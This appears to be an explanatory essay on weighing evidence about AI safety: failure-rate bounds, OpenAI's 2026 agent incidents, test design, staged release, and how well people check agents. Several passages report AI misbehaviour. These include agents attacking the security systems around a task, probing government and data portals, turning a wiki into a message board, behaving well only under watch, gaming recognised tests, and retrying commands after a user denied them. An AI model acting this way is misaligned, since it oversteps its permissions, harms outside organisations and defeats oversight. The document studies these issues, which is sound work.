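If a system has a small probability r of failing in each independent trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. So after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure.

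To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the team needs about 47,000 trials in all.

Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because at a million actions a day it would mean 100 harmful actions daily. The agents in the monitoring example, which take ten harmful actions a day, would complete 30,000 trials without a failure about 74% of the time.

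The rule also works with time in place of trials, if use is steady. When OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it reported no serious circumvention of safeguards over several weeks. If that means six weeks, the upper bound is 3/6 of a serious incident per week, or one every two weeks. The record is encouraging but too short to show that such incidents are rare.

OpenAI reported another clean result when it tested whether models would attack the security systems around a task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Even ten clean tests would be convincing evidence that Astra is less prone to this than Sol, because Sol would get through ten in a row only about once in 3,700 attempts. Showing that Astra's rate is very low would take many more clean tests. The upper bound on that rate would be 3% after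 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000, but OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many tests it ran.

The rule holds only if the trials are representative of the use people care about, and they aren't if the system behaves differently when the stakes are higher. Suppose one task in 1,000 gives an agent a chance to gain something valuable by breaking the rules. Among 30,000 tasks without a violation, only about 30 would have offered that chance, so the upper bound on how often the agent would take it is 3/30, or 10%. If none of the tasks offered it, the record provides no evidence about whether the agent would take it.

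A new version of the model can also invalidate the record, as the difference between Sol and Astra shows. A firm whose agent does 1,000 tasks a day needs a month to collect 30,000 trials. If the developer replaces the model every month, the firm never has a record of more than 30,000 trials to rely on, unless it has good reason to think the new version behaves like the old one.

A system may also behave well because it recognises that someone is watching. Its record is then evidence of how it behaves under monitoring, and may remain a good guide while the monitoring continues. But if people stop monitoring because the record is clean, they remove the system's reason for behaving well.

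Finally, monitoring data include only the failures that someone notices. Ten million sessions without a top-level alert would put the rate of such alerts below 3 in 10 million. If the monitor detects only a tenth of serious incidents, the bound on the rate of serious incidents is ten times higher, or 3 in a million. The data put no bound on the rate of any kind of incident that the monitor can't detect.

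### Late discoveries

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

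No alert led anyone to stop the agent. OpenAI found the case while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency's security staff read the message the next day, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

The agency closed the portal 89 days after the agent accessed it. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the case and at least 29 more to report it, and the agency took five to respond. Faster detection would have saved the most time, but the reporting delay was the easiest to avoid, because OpenAI already knew about the case and only the agency could fix the portal.

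Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Checking a mistaken warning would have taken the agency a few days, while silence left open a weakness that an AI agent had already found. When a false alarm would do so much less harm than silence, even a fairly uncertain finding justifies a warning.

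The email went to the agency's public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the responsible minister admitted that the agency could handle the inbox better and noted that it also attracts hoaxes. A direct contact for AI developers would keep a serious warning out of that inbox.

Tom's Hardware also describes OpenAI's 16 September rules for publishing incidents. Cases that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication can protect the organisation while it repairs a weakness, but that is no reason to delay telling the organisation. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company ranks cases by severity and has not disclosed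 them as fast as it would have liked. Ranking is reasonable when there are many cases, but a case's severity may be unclear until the affected organisation has checked its own systems.

Outsiders found some of the activity before OpenAI made it public. On 7 September, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents had turned the site into a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Two days later, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described discoveries by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers.

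The research nonprofit Transluce then searched the public records of urlquery.net, a web security service, and reported its findings in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). It traced unintended use of the service by AI agents back to at least 6 March, with weaker signs from November 2025. It also found attempts to hack three providers of public data in May and June, and linked two of these to agents that OpenAI had confirmed were its own. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, but the records are incomplete. The agents seem to have been doing ordinary searches for data, so monitoring only tasks that call for hacking would have missed these attempts.

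The first of these dates falls before OpenAI's monitor reached five months without a top-level alert. The two findings are compatible because the monitor covered internal coding sessions, so its lack of top-level alerts was not evidence about agents searching the web in training or tests.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported a crude, failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education site on 17 June, among more than 200,000 requests that agents made while apparently looking up school statistics. Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* quotes the department as saying it found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases. OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had accessed public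 data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

Outside investigators like these can find only what leaves a public trace, and they usually can't see the agents' instructions or reasoning. Cable and colleagues also found 13 attack attempts among 899 requests to Canada's national library and archives. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers could not confidently say whose agents were responsible. A developer that keeps complete records of its own agents could check whether they made the attempts.

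## When to gather more evidence and when to decide

People can nearly always learn more about an AI system before deciding what to do with it. They can run another test, wait for other researchers' findings, or try the system on a few users. All of this takes time and some of it is risky, so they have to decide when to stop.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves when a decision maker can see a test result before choosing. A test has this kind of value only if some result would change the choice.

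In the release example, a safe release gains 1 and an unsafe one loses 99, so at a 5% risk the staff hold unless they can learn more.

Suppose they can run the test that a safe agent passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 10%. They would release the agent after a pass and hold it after a failure. The chance that the agent is safe and passes is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. The chance that it is unsafe and passes is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005. The plan is therefore worth

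0.9025 × 1 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.41

Holding without a test is worth 0, so the test is worth 0.41. The staff should be willing to give up as much as 41% of the benefit of a safe release to run it.

If an unsafe agent recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, the same plan is worth −3.55. A pass lowers the risk slightly, but the staff would still do better to hold, so the test is worth nothing to them. With perfect knowledge, the staff would release the agent in the 95% of cases where it is safe, so that knowledge would be worth 0.95, and no study of the agent can be worth more.

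The value of the better test also depends on what the staff believe beforehand.

| Risk before the test | Best choice without the test | Value of that choice | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Release | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.5% | Release | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1% | Either | 0 | 0.84 |
| 5% | Hold | 0 | 0.41 |
| 10% | Hold | 0 | 0 |

The test is most useful at the 1% threshold, where the staff are least sure whether to release or hold the system. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would still hold it after a pass, and someone who puts the risk at 0.05% would still release it after a failure. People who disagree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether a test is worth running, even if they agree on its accuracy.

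Several weak tests can be worth running together even when none is worth running alone. Suppose an unsafe agent passes a test half the time and a safe one passes 95% of the time. One pass lowers the risk that the agent is unsafe from 5% to 2.7%, two independent passes lower it to 1.4%, and three to 0.76%. Passing one or two tests can't justify a release, so they are worth nothing by themselves. A team that judged each test separately would therefore never run the first, even though all three together are worth 0.20.

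These figures are correct only if the three tests have different weaknesses. If an unsafe agent that passes the first test always passes the other two, the risk after three passes is still about 3%, and the staff should hold off. They would learn more from one test of a different kind.

### When to stop testing

A team can decide after each test whether to run another, instead of fixing the number in advance, by using a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The team multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the results so far and compares the product with two boundaries. It stops and treats the system as unsafe if the product reaches the upper boundary, or as safe if the product falls to the lower one. Otherwise, the team runs another test.

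The boundaries depend on how often the team is willing to be wrong. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a miss, they are approximately

upper boundary = (1 − β) / α

lower boundary = β / (1 − α)

Suppose the staff accept a 10% chance of holding back a safe agent and a 5% chance of releasing an unsafe one. The boundaries are then 9.5 and 0.056. With the test that an unsafe agent passes half the time, each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.53 and each failure multiplies it by 10. An agent that fails the first test crosses the upper boundary. One that passes five in a row falls below the lower boundary, and the risk that it is unsafe is then 0.21%. An agent that passes the first test and fails the second has a ratio of 5.3 and needs eight more passes in a row before the staff can release it.

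Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, when the results are independent, no other method with the same error rates needs fewer tests on average. In the example, the staff keep testing while the risk is between about 0.3% and 33%. If they have to decide now and can't run another test, the right cut-off is the 1% threshold, which lies inside that range.

The boundaries should depend on how harmful each error is and how much value each test uses up. After three passes, releasing the agent is worth 0.24. Running a fourth test first, and holding the agent if it fails, raises that to 0.57, a gain of 0.33. After five passes, a sixth test would add less than 0.06. If each test uses up 0.1, the staff should run the fourth and fifth and then stop. If a miss were more harmful, the bottom boundary would be lower, and the staff would need more passes before release. If a false alarm were more harmful,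 the top boundary would be higher, and they would need more failures before giving up. As each test uses up more value, the boundaries move closer together, until the staff should decide without more testing.

This method assumes that the staff know how often safe and unsafe systems pass and that one result doesn't affect the next. An AI system that adapts to its tests breaks both assumptions. If an unsafe system recognises the tests and passes all of them, the staff will calculate a risk of 0.21% after five passes. The actual risk is 6.4%, higher than before the tests, because some safe systems fail by accident and the unsafe ones never do.

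Developers also change the system between tests. After a failure, they usually train it to stop the behaviour they saw. The next result comes from a different system, which may have learned only to pass that test, so they need to restart the count of passed tests, using tests the system hasn't seen. Ignoring a failure and retesting the same system is worse. If staff retest it until it passes five times in a row, even an unsafe system that passes half the time will do so after 62 tests on average.

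*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies a similar method to AI far more capable than people. In one model, the risk that launching the system would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and the developer doesn't know which. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and the developer runs a new test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails its test 20% of the time, so the tests are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they do identify the riskiest systems.

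Under the best plan in this model, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing its tests and waits longer if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a launch date in advance. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if decision makers are willing to act on the results. His model also assumes that a dangerous system doesn't try to pass the tests, so it leaves out the problem of adaptation.

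### Keeping a choice open

Economists began studying a related problem in the 1970s while trying to put a value on wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop land now or preserve it for the time being. People can develop preserved land later, but they can't restore a wilderness once they have built over it. If they may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an additional benefit, because they will still be able to act on what they learn. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

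This benefit is a form of option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. The OECD uses the more exact name "quasi-option value". It arises only if people are uncertain, can't undo one of the choices, and have a chance to learn more.

Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights, which it could never recall, and puts the risk that the model is unsafe at 0.5%. With the stakes of the release example, publishing now is worth 0.50. Waiting a month would lose a tenth of the benefit. If the developer would learn nothing in that month, waiting is worth only 0.40, so it should publish now. If it would learn whether the model is safe, waiting is worth 0.90. The option value is the difference between 0.90 and 0.40, or 0.50. A developer that publishes whenever the expected value of publishing is positive leaves this option value out of its decision.

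*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that option value and the value of information are related but distinct. In this example the value of information is 0.40, because without the information the developer would have published at once and gained 0.50.

Waiting is much less useful if the developer can withdraw the model before it does serious harm. This is a good reason for the developer to offer a model through its own servers first, where it can cut off access, and to consider publishing the weights later. Even then, some things can't be undone. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research itself as irreversible, because people who have learned how to build a bomb keep that knowledge.

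Arrow and Fisher's argument also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Economists who study AI disagree about whether that assumption holds for AI.

### Learning by waiting or by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) keeps the assumption and models a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of disaster is 20%, and each industry using the technology when disaster strikes has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected yearly loss, which depends on the chance of disaster, the chance that the industry can't switch back, and the damage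 if it can't.

People in this model learn about the risk only by living through years without a disaster. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, so each year without one is only weak evidence that none will happen. Ten such years lower the probability of a disaster from 20% to about 13%, and twenty lower it to about 8%. Industries where the possible damage is smallest should adopt the technology first, and the rest should follow at an increasing pace. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

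In the model, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because damage grows with the technology's power, so being stuck with it is worse. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them.

However, the 60-year figure depends heavily on one choice of numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so they count a loss next year as about 4% less important than the same loss today. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year is about 71 times as bad as its first year alone. One that grows by 3.8% is 500 times as bad, because the growth almost cancels the discounting. The direction of their result is more believable than the number of years, and they themselves advise caution about their conclusions.

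Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption about learning, which he calls "lab learning". He compares it with learning by doing, in which harm becomes known only when people use the technology. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of potential users who have it.

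Suppose the stakes of the release example apply in each of two periods, and releasing the agent to everyone in the first reveals for certain whether it is safe. If the developer can then withdraw an unsafe agent, release is worthwhile up to a risk of about 2%, twice the usual threshold, because a safe agent goes on producing benefits in the second period. If the developer can't withdraw the agent and the risk is 1%, releasing it to half the users first is best. A larger first group would be more likely to reveal any harm, but more people would then be stuck with an unsafe agent. At the staff's estimate of 5%, holding the agent back is still best in both cases.

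Gans summarises how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period, compared with a world in which nobody could learn anything:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if AI already looked worthwhile; otherwise possibly faster |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if AI already looked worthwhile; otherwise no change |

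He thinks learning in the lab works best when a product behaves much the same there as it does outside. For example, tests may show what a chatbot tells one student, but they can't easily show how schools will change once every student has one.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives each side some support. The failures of its long-running model came to light only when people used it, though use by OpenAI's own staff was enough to reveal them. But its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a system kept in the lab can still cause harm outside it.

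Bostrom expects people to learn most from working with the real system. He assumes that safety work will progress very quickly for the first weeks or months after a sufficiently advanced system exists, continue fairly quickly for about a year, and then slow down. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. This plan would be dangerous if developers couldn't contain the system during the pause, or if safety work didn't speed up as he assumes.

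*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a regulator wants to control a developer that knows at least as much as the regulator does but is too willing to take risks. The paper's solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the developer may scale up the technology by each date. The regulator sets each new cap based on the evidence so far.

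Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives the public a better worst-case result than their cap, whatever the developer may privately know. A developer that stays below the cap has either seen something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and the public benefits from its caution. The cap limits a developer that would like to go faster. The regulator never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway, which matters because developers will ignore a rule they expect to change. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and how anyone would enforce them.

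### When a staged release is a fair test

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users and extends access if nothing goes wrong. Offering the agent in the release example to 1% of users has an expected value of −0.04 before counting what the developer learns. If the first stage is as informative as the better test, with 90% of unsafe agents and only 5% of safe ones causing visible trouble, that information is worth 0.41, which more than makes up for the expected loss.

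A small first stage may reveal far less than that. If Gans is right that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of users, releasing an unsafe agent to 1% of users has only a 1% chance of exposing it. To bring the risk that the agent is unsafe from 5% to below 1%, the developer would have to release it to about 81% of users and see no harm, and a test that large would be nearly as dangerous as a full release.

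A staged release is a fair test only if the developer can learn about harm faster than the harm spreads. Monitoring the first users closely helps because it can reveal problems that would otherwise go unnoticed until thousands of people used the system. The harm must also appear early and grow with the number of users. A staged release is therefore a poor test of an agent that could disable a power grid, because one user is enough to cause the harm. It could also miss a gradual loss of skill among office workers, which might take years to show.

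What developers learn from an early release also depends on who the users are. Testing an agent with trusted companies can show whether it deletes files by mistake, but not how criminals would use it.

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text. It published four versions of increasing size between February and November. When it published the largest, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it. But the smaller versions were weaker, so the lack of misuse was limited evidence about the largest one. Other researchers had also published their own copy of the full-size model in August, so OpenAI no longer controlled when a model of that size became public.

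Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a regulator could stage adoption by industry, letting industries with little potential for harm adopt AI freely and keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen. Individual firms would not choose this order, because the industries where AI could do the most damage to society may be the ones where firms would bear the least of that damage. The regulator needs to know roughly where the greatest damage could occur, which is easier than measuring the damage exactly.

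### What waiting costs

Even a good test may take too long. Suppose a newer model will replace the agent in a year, so each month of delay removes a twelfth of the benefit. The test that was worth 0.41 is worth 0.18 if it takes three months, and nothing if it takes five and a half. A faster test that makes more errors could then be the better choice.

Delaying powerful AI could mean that people die whom it would have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system might cure most diseases and even ageing. He supposes that it would raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. On that assumption, if the only alternative were never to build it, launching it immediately would increase average remaining life unless the chance that it killed everyone were above about 97%.

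This figure counts only people alive now. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be bad partly because it would prevent future generations would accept far less risk. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that it leaves out other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

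Another of Bostrom's results, which doesn't depend on such a long life expectancy, is that the longest delays make sense when safety work is slow but still lowers the risk enough each year to justify waiting. If the work is very fast, the risk soon falls far enough that there is no reason to wait longer, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. In the release example, if a month's delay loses 0.05 in value, it must lower the risk by about 0.05 percentage points to be worthwhile.

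Waiting can also add risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes the risk of each new step in capability from the risk of having a capable system in use, which builds up month by month. If developers take the same steps more slowly, people are exposed to each system for longer. The delay still helps if safety researchers learn enough in that time.

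In one of Gan's scenarios, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, lowers this to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best plan he tested that also slowed capability research lowered it by less than one more percentage point. These figures depend on the numbers he assumed and are not forecasts. Slowing capability research also becomes more attractive once customers have given up a lot of computing power. But his result is a good reason to ask what researchers will do with the time a delay gives them.

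A developer that waits for more evidence may also be overtaken by a competitor. Gan models this risk by allowing any new capability to arrive at most 12 months late. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous system, holding back may protect nobody, and test results obtained after that release may be too late to matter.

Finally, a study may never end, because there is always another test to run, and a team that ignores the time and money testing takes will usually find a reason to run it. The system stays on hold in the meantime, which has the same effect as a refusal, but nobody has to defend the decision. Bostrom warns that a short pause on AI development could likewise become permanent without anyone formally choosing that.

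### Delays with a question

A team can avoid endless study by writing down, before the delay begins, what it wants to find out and which results would lead it to release or hold the system. It also needs a deadline and a choice it will make if the results haven't settled the question by then. In the release example, the staff could agree to use Wald's boundaries but run no more than 12 tests, and to hold the agent if the results are still between the boundaries after the last test. If the team can't name any result that would change its choice, it should decide now.

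In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed the best-known call for a delay in AI, a letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write safety rules that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but the letter set no measurable result that would end the pause. According to the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, no noticeable pause followed, so nobody knows what six months would have produced.

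Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the letter now looks premature, because more powerful systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. In any case, a good outcome is weak evidence that going ahead was the right choice. If the risk of disaster is 5%, going ahead will turn out fine 19 times out of 20.

An earlier pause in biology did take place, and it was meant to answer a clear question. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza or two dangerous coronaviruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, and it commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new procedure for reviewing such projects one by one. Scientists continued to disagree about how dangerous the research was.

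When OpenAI paused its long-running model, it asked whether new safeguards would catch the kinds of failure it had already seen. It could answer that by replaying the earlier incidents. A much broader question, such as whether the model was safe, would have taken far longer to answer and might have been unanswerable.

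## How well people check an AI's work

Many safeguards depend on a person to block harmful actions. For example, a coding agent asks for permission before it runs a command, and OpenAI's monitor pauses a session until someone has reviewed it. These safeguards work only as well as the person can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Researchers have measured this ability in several settings.

### What a veto is worth

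The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, is a simple model of a human veto. An AI system whose only goal is to benefit the human it works for is considering an action, but it doesn't know how much the action would benefit her. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let her approve or reject it.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to +60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves in the 60% of cases where she would benefit, gaining 30 on average, and rejects the booking otherwise. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

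Now suppose Alice makes the wrong choice at random a share e of the time. She loses some of the 18 by rejecting good bookings. She also approves some bad ones, which come up 40% of the time and are worth −20 on average. Asking is then worth

(1 − e) × 18 − e × 8 = 18 − 26e

This falls to 10 when e is about 31%. If Alice errs more often than that, Rob would serve her better by booking without asking.

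Approving a bad booking leaves her no worse off than having no veto, because Rob would have made that booking anyway, but rejecting a good one loses something she would have had. If she catches a share c of the bad bookings and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones, her veto adds 8c − 18f compared with approving everything. If she catches 14% of the bad bookings, her veto adds at most 1.1, and it does harm once she rejects more than about 6% of the good ones.

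A veto can also be better than no check but still too weak to justify going ahead. In the release example, releasing the agent unchecked is worth −4.0 and holding it back is worth 0. Adding a reviewer who catches 14% of unsafe agents and never rejects a safe one raises the value of going ahead only to −3.3. For the staff to rely on the reviewer's approval, a reviewer who never rejects a safe agent would have to catch at least 81% of unsafe ones.

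Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI system in their game does best by asking whenever it thinks an action could turn out either good or bad. Neth objects that the proof needs strong assumptions. The system must value information, but it may prefer not to learn something that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to worst cases or isn't certain it will revise its beliefs correctly.

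The proof also assumes that Alice's answer reveals what she really wants. But she might be lying or mistaken about her own wishes, or Rob might mishear her. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and +90 to her. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so an error rate above about 1.2% makes asking the worse choice. The more confident the system is, the less human error it takes to make it stop asking. That is reasonable if its confidence is well founded. But people wanted a system that would defer to them even if its designers had made a mistake about what people value. Neth points out that designers could just as easily give it the wrong initial beliefs.

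In the game, a rejection is also final, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes agents that look for another way to proceed after a user denies a request. The agent may then try a different command with the same result, which the user also has to recognise.

### Mistakes that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 36 people checked a coding agent's work. Each person used the agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a mistake that made the supplied tests fail in another two, and had a silent defect in the last two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

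The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They also rated their confidence that the code met every requirement, and in 79% of the rated failures the score was 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a manager would learn very little by asking them how sure they were.

Most of them did check the code, as a count of how far they got with the 71 defects shows:

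| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check of this kind.

In one task, the code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. People who checked a specific risk fixed 26 of 40 defects, and everyone else fixed 2 of 31. The check may not explain the whole difference, because better programmers may be both more likely to think of such a check and better at repairing code.

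Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the gap doesn't prove that slower checking would have caught more defects.

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task whose tests had failed, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The true rate could be as low as 29% in the first case and as high as 41% in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

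The 39% detection rate is also specific to these defects, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If a reviewer with a 39% detection rate and no false alarms approved the agent in the release example, the risk would fall only from 5% to 3.1%.

### When the right answer is in view

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a much easier task. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggested mark was always wrong, because the exercise deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers attributed the suggested mark at random to a colleague or an AI system, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

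When the suggested mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were about 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average. Those who thought it came from an AI were 0.3 points, or 22%, further away, after adjusting for differences between the teachers and their regions. Without this adjustment, the difference is 0.2 points, or 14%.

When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no statistically significant difference. The 95% interval for the AI label's effect runs from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark to 0.41 points further away, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for low marks.

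The larger problem is that teachers in both groups corrected too little. The suggestion was 3 points off, and teachers removed only about half of that error even when they thought a colleague had made it. Some may have had other reasons for their marks, such as sympathy for a pupil. But people also stay close to a number they see before forming their own view, whoever supplied it, which psychologists call anchoring. Replacing the AI with a human colleague would have removed only a small part of the error.

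The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with AI check it more carefully.

Doctors have made similar mistakes. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one, patients recovered just as often without the treatment. The doctors could see the results but didn't notice that the treatment didn't work, and they did no better than the lay people in an earlier study.

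In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although the two overlapped. Reviewers can therefore trust an AI too little as well as too much. In the off-switch game, rejecting good advice is the error that can make having a veto worse than not having one.

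### What users approve

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its own coding agent, describes approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests.

The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless. To find out whether reviewers are checking, someone has to insert a request they should refuse.

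Anthropic checked whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed such a command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

These people were working in a test environment with nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer on a real project. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect differences between testers, if those who approved everything quickly reached 50 requests sooner. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. But the catch rate would have to be several times higher in real work for these approvals to provide much protection.

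Smaller studies also found that people often don't read permission requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative; a few cases involved both.

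Even a careful reader may be unable to judge a request that gives too little information. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how AI agent products ask for permission, found that most requests show only the raw command on a single line.

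These habits also make approvals a poor record of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that a tool that learns from past approvals could mistake this for growing trust. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry that if developers reward a system during training for winning approval from tired people, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking. They do not claim to have observed this.

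### Bias, vigilance and skill

Poor checking has several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can affect even someone who is rested, skilled and looking at a single case, as the teachers were. People show this bias when they correct the same mistake less often if they think a machine made it.

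Reviewers become less vigilant over a session. A reviewer who has approved 50 harmless requests expects the next one to be harmless, and is usually right. People who only watch a process also lose track of it, so they are slower to understand a problem when one appears. Researchers can detect a loss of vigilance by planting the same kind of error early and late in a session and comparing how many people catch it. Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% fits this pattern.

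People who hand a job to a machine stop practising it, and after months or years they may be unable to recognise a mistake even when they are alert and suspicious. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the operator must still handle the rare and difficult cases but no longer does the routine work that would maintain the necessary skills. People new to a job may never acquire those skills.

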